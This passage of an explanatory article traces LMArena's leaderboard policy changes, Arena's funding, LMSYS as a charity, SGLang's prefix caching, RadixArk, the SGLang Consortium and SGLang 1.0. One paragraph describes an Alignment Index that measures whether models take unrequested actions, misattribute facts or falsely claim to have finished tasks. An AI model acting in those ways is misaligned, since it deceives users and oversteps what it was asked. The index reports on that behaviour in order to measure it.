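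It also promised to mark models it had retired. The researchers had counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles, but the official list of retired models had only 47. Among models with open licenses, 88% to 89% had almost stopped appearing, compared with 80% of proprietary models.

The third change was a "provisional" label for some new scores. LMArena had been publishing a score once a model had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing. It now planned to label the score provisional until the model received another 2,000 votes after release, but only if the model's developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. By the researchers' count, Meta's 27 models would have triggered the label, but Google's 10 would not have.

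LMArena did not adopt the paper's main recommendation, to publish the score of every model tested, including private ones. It argued that people should be able to try a model and check its score themselves, and wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models. But earlier that month, the leaderboard had included a version of Maverick that differed from the public one. LMArena also did not adopt a fixed limit on private versions; the researchers had suggested three at a time.

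### Paid by the companies it ranks

The company raised its first funding, a $100 million round, three weeks after the paper appeared. Andreessen Horowitz, which had sponsored the Arena when it accepted only gifts, led the round with UC Investments, the University of California's investment arm. This made the university that had hosted the project a part owner of the company. In a statement published by LMArena, Bucky Moore of Lightspeed, another investor, called the Arena's record of how models perform "one of the most valuable data assets in AI".

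On September 16, 2025, LMArena launched its first commercial product, AI Evaluations. Customers, including companies whose models it ranks, pay for detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena users. They also receive samples of the feedback and guaranteed delivery dates.

LMArena promised to evaluate all models by the same method, whatever its commercial interests, to keep the leaderboard free, and to offer flexible prices to non-profit institutions and developers of open-weight models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* can't show whether payment has affected the rankings, because its data end five months before the product went on sale. The unequal treatment it described developed while the Arena was still a university project supported by gifts.

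The new policy replaced a commitment to release 20% of the Arena's votes periodically with a less specific promise to keep "key datasets" public. The company continued to publish some of its work. Arena lists a dataset of 140,000 conversations from 2025, as well as Arena-Rank, the open-source program that calculates the rankings. Visitors would cast 140,000 votes in about two days at the rate LMArena reported in September 2025, which was two million votes a month.

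| Date announced | Round | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 21, 2025 | Seed | $100 million | About $600 million | Andreessen Horowitz, UC Investments | No paid product yet |
| January 6, 2026 | Series A | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Felicis, UC Investments | $30 million |
| October 8, 2026 | Series B | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures | More than $100 million |

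LMArena (2026) announced the January valuation in a press release, and *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), by its law firm, Cooley, gives the same figures. On January 28 the company shortened its name to Arena, saying it had "outgrown the 'LM'", short for language model, and reported more than five million monthly users.

On June 29, Arena's *$100M in eight months* announced that the company's annualized revenue had passed $100 million. This figure projects recent sales over a full year, so it does not mean that the company had already earned that much. According to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, the chief executive acknowledged that customers pay for what they use, so the revenue is not recurring in the way that subscription revenue is.

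HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported the October round, which brought the total raised to $450 million. Arena released an Alignment Index at the same time to measure how models depart from what people want. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) that the index checks whether models take actions nobody requested, misattribute facts or statements, or falsely claim to have finished a task. Arena argued that the world needs a neutral third party to check these things and that it had begun to fill that role. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth.

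## LMSYS as a non-profit, SGLang and RadixArk, 2024 to 2026

### A public charity

The group formed a non-profit, LMSYS Corp., in September 2024. It is a 501(c)(3) organization, meaning a charity exempt from US federal income tax. Its stated purpose is to incubate early-stage open-source and research projects.

LMSYS is also a public charity, so it must raise money from a broad range of donors. A charity that depends on one or two donors normally counts as a private foundation and faces stricter rules. Under the usual test, at least a third of a charity's support over five years must come from the public, and gifts from any one company count toward that third only up to 2% of total support. A charity funded only by companies would therefore need at least 17 donors. LMSYS's *Donations* lists 19 and explains that the group needs many sources of funding to keep its status.

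The donations pay for computing and open-source development, and LMSYS accepts GPUs and cloud credits as well as cash. All six of the Arena's early sponsors are on the donor list. Most of the other donors, including Nvidia, AMD, Google Cloud, Nebius, Voltage Park and RunPod, make chips or rent out computers. They have a commercial interest in free software that runs models faster on their machines.

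On November 23, 2025, LMSYS's board announced a fellowship for full-time PhD students in the United States who have contributed significantly to open-source AI infrastructure, especially LMSYS's main projects.

In 2023, students and their advisers wrote most of the posts on the LMSYS blog. In the second half of 2025, LMSYS published posts by teams at Nvidia, Intel, Oracle and the Chinese companies Meituan and MiniMax, nearly all about running models on SGLang.

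### How SGLang avoids repeated work

SGLang is a serving engine, like vLLM, and is best known for a feature that avoids processing the same text twice. A model has to process every token of a prompt before it can answer, and many prompts begin with the same text. A company's chatbot may start every conversation with the same page of instructions, and each new message in a chat goes to the model together with the whole conversation so far. If the engine discards its results after each answer, it must process all that text again.

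In January 2024, Lianmin Zheng, Ying Sheng and ten colleagues introduced RadixAttention, which keeps the results for reuse. It stores them in a radix tree, a type of prefix tree: prompts that begin alike share a branch, which splits where their texts first differ. Suppose that each word is one token and the first prompt is "You are a travel guide. Where should I eat in Rome?" The engine processes all 11 words and stores the results. A second prompt asks the same question about Oslo. The engine follows the stored branch for ten words, reuses those results and processes only "Oslo". A third prompt has the same opening sentence but then asks "What should I pack?", so the engine reuses five words and processes four. The tree now looks like this:

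```
You are a travel guide.
├── Where should I eat in
│   ├── Rome?
│   └── Oslo?
└── What should I pack?
```

The three prompts contain 31 words, and the engine has processed 16 of them. The saving would be much larger if the prompts shared a page of instructions instead of one sentence.

The engine can reuse stored work only from the start of a prompt. The numbers it stores for each token depend on all the tokens before it, so if the first word differs, nothing after it can be reused. Developers can get more reuse by putting fixed instructions first and the parts that change last. When GPU memory fills up, the engine deletes the least recently used ends of branches and keeps the beginnings that other prompts still share.

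Brevis Research, a small research site, quotes the SGLang paper's main result as "up to 6.4x higher throughput" (work completed per second) than the leading systems of the time. This is a best case, because RadixAttention doesn't speed up prompts that have nothing in common. In February 2024 the team also described a faster way to produce JSON, a data format with strict rules about punctuation and field names. Where the rules allow only one continuation, the engine can fill in several tokens at once instead of running the model for each.

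When several servers run copies of the same model, a prompt benefits only if it reaches a server that already has stored results for its beginning. In December 2024 the team added a load balancer to SGLang that sends each prompt to the server most likely to have a match. They reported up to 1.9 times the throughput, with stored results reused 3.8 times as often.

Coding agents then made stored results more useful. One SGLang user found that an agent's conversations often passed 25,000 tokens in about eight turns, and that nearly every request required a lot of reprocessing unless the engine kept all the earlier results. HiCache, which the team introduced in September 2025, moves results that don't fit in GPU memory to ordinary memory or external storage.

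### Scale of use

SGLang's developers say in its documentation that the software runs on more than 400,000 GPUs and generates trillions of tokens a day. One trillion tokens a day spread over 400,000 GPUs is about 29 tokens per second for each GPU, while the developers got about 70 per second from a small OpenAI model on a single Nvidia desktop computer. Unless the daily total is many trillions, a lot of those GPUs are probably idle for much of the day or doing other work.

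Companies that use SGLang also improve it. At a meeting during Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, LinkedIn engineers described a faster way to handle requests that need the model to read text but not write any, as in ranking search results. LMSYS's *Highlights of SGLang at NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026) reports that the method gave two to three times the throughput on Nvidia's H100 GPUs and that LinkedIn contributed the code to SGLang.

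Estimates of the number of contributors vary. RadixArk, the company that grew out of the project, wrote in May 2026 of "thousands of contributors". In July, LMSYS's *RadixArk Joins Forces with Google to Bring Full SGLang Features to TPUs* (2026) gave figures of just over 1,700 contributors and more than 30,000 GitHub stars. BestHub, a technology news site, reported that RadixArk has offered free credits on its hosted platform to anyone who stars the project, so the stars are a weak measure of popularity.

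### From Berkeley and Stanford to RadixArk

Accounts of who started SGLang differ, as do accounts of who founded LMSYS. RadixArk credits "Sheng and others", Ant Ling names Zheng as the early initiator, and TechCrunch's *Sources*, from January 2026, traces the project to Ion Stoica's laboratory at Berkeley. The January 2024 launch post supports a shared origin. It lists Zheng and Sheng as joint lead authors, with co-authors including Stoica and Joseph Gonzalez from Berkeley and Stanford professors Clark Barrett and Christos Kozyrakis.

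Sheng joined Elon Musk's company xAI in 2024 and co-led the team that served its Grok models, according to the profile site YesPress. The company used SGLang, which xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin later called "a crucial part of the infrastructure", though by then he had invested in Sheng's new company.

Sheng left xAI in August 2025 to start that company, RadixArk, with Banghua Zhu, who had worked at Nvidia. Sheng is chief executive and Zhu is chief technology officer. Zhu had worked on Chatbot Arena and S-LoRA but was not an author of SGLang's launch post. RadixArk describes its founders as "the creators and core maintainers of SGLang", which leaves out Zheng. SGLang's speaker list for its 2026 summit gives Zheng's employer as Meta.

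TechCrunch, citing two unnamed people, reported on January 21, 2026 that investors had recently valued RadixArk at about $400 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Accel. It could not confirm how much the company had raised. On May 5, RadixArk announced a $100 million seed round, led by Accel with Spark Capital, at a post-money valuation of $400 million. This was almost certainly the same round, since the lead investor and valuation match TechCrunch's report. A post-money valuation includes the new investment, so the investors got about a quarter of the company. The Arena company had raised $100 million a year earlier at a valuation of about $600 million.

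Nvidia's venture arm, AMD and the chip designer MediaTek also invested, and the chief executives of Intel and Broadcom invested personally. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD back $100M round for AI tooling startup RadixArk* (2026) also lists Databricks, which Stoica co-founded, but RadixArk's own investor list does not include it.

RadixArk plans to sell a platform on which companies can train, adapt and run their own models. TechCrunch reported in January that RadixArk already charged for hosting, and that vLLM's developers were taking a similar path from open-source project to company. Zhou and Fang (2026) wrote in Accel's *Our Investment in RadixArk* that the company's "primary goal" is to support SGLang and Miles, its other open-source project, and that it will develop commercial products over time. These priorities may change, since Accel will eventually want a return on its investment.

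RadixArk released Miles in November 2025 for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from graded results. Training may require a huge number of attempts, which the model generates using SGLang. But SGLang and the training program calculate slightly differently, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token. The model then learns from attempts that don't quite match what the training program would have produced.

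Miles corrects for this by weighting each attempt according to the difference. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, Miles also records which parameters SGLang used and makes the training program use the same ones.

### Who controls SGLang

LMSYS is SGLang's non-profit host, but the project's maintainers have the most direct control over its code because they review and approve changes. According to SemiAnalysis' *SGLang*, they include staff of RadixArk, Meta, Nvidia and AMD. Chowdhry (2026) wrote in *RadixArk Launches With $100 Million In Seed Funding* that RadixArk "will steward SGLang". That goes further than RadixArk's own announcement, which credits the community of contributors with stewardship. LMSYS calls the company "a maintainer", one of several.

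LMSYS and RadixArk work closely together. RadixArk's staff led the official SGLang training session at GTC, and RadixArk and SGLang held a joint reception there. LMSYS announces RadixArk's products and partnerships on its blog. The vision stated on an SGLang and LMSYS summit page is "making frontier-level AI infrastructure open and accessible to everyone", and Sheng described RadixArk's mission in almost the same words.

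On November 12, 2026, LMSYS launched the SGLang Consortium with nine companies. LMSYS described it as bringing hardware, model and infrastructure companies together with SGLang's maintainers to make inference, the running of trained models, more efficient. The launch came on the first day of a two-day conference in San Francisco. LMSYS's *SGLang Summit 2026* lists RadixArk, Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google and Meta among the conference's sponsors.

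Most of the consortium's other members have ties to RadixArk, and several also give money or computing to LMSYS:

| Member | On LMSYS's donor list | Tie to RadixArk |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Yes | Invested through its venture arm |
| AMD | Yes | Invested |
| Intel | No | Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, invested personally |
| Google | Yes, through Google Cloud and Kaggle | Partner in adapting SGLang to Google's TPU chips; a Gemini product lead, Logan Kilpatrick, invested personally |
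| Thinking Machines Lab | No | Its chief technology officer, Soumith Chintala, invested personally |
| Meta | No | None in the funding announcement |
| Cloudflare | No | None in the funding announcement |
| Modal | No | None in the funding announcement |
| RadixArk | No | Not applicable |

Five of the eight other members therefore have a financial tie to RadixArk, either directly or through a senior employee. Their interests may still conflict, because AMD and Intel compete with Nvidia and want SGLang to run well on their own chips, and Modal sells hosting, as RadixArk does. This gives the members reasons to keep any one company from dominating the project, and a neutral non-profit host is useful to all of them. But LMSYS also depends on donations from some of these companies, which makes it harder to settle disputes between them impartially.

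SGLang's open-source license provides another check, because other developers could copy the code and continue it separately if RadixArk or anyone else ran the project badly. They would still need people who know the code well enough to maintain it, and many of those people work for RadixArk.

### Version 1.0

On December 4, 2026, the SGLang team released version 1.0, which has no single major new feature. SGLang had first appeared on PyPI, the main download site for Python software, in January 2024, and more than 150 releases followed, about one a week. According to LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026), the project had mostly favored fast development over stable interfaces, the commands and settings that other software relies on. It often supported new models on the day they came out, but it also renamed or replaced settings, so a company running SGLang on thousands of GPUs might have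 to rewrite its scripts after an update.

The team wrote that this trade-off had become "harder to justify", citing the launch of the consortium and the hundreds of thousands of GPUs that run SGLang. From version 1.0 on, compatibility and predictable upgrades take priority. The developers will not remove or rename a documented setting unless an earlier 1.x release has warned users of the change. Experimental features, including a new serving system written in the programming language Rust, are exempt.

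SGLang will also stop overriding its users' settings. One example is in speculative decoding, where a fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. Two of SGLang's speculative decoding methods allow only one value for a particular setting. If an operator chose another value, earlier versions changed it, issued a warning and continued, but version 1.0 will refuse to start. This is less convenient at first, but operators will no longer risk running a system for weeks with settings they didn't choose.

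The team has yet to publish a full compatibility policy, which will specify the stable interfaces and how long SGLang will support an old setting after the first warning. Version 1.0 also removed the gateway that distributed requests among servers. Its replacement, sgl-router, cannot yet encrypt connections, limit how many requests a customer sends, check customers' access keys or serve several models. PyTorchKR's *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026), on a Korean forum for users of the PyTorch programming library, warned the next day that the project had not yet published a guide to switching.

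PyTorchKR also found that version 1.0 lacked two security fixes that the project's tracker had listed for it. One adds access keys to the server for image and video models. The other stops SGLang from fetching images or videos from private network addresses, because an outsider could use such requests to reach a company's internal systems. The developers had added both fixes to the main code, but not to the version they released.
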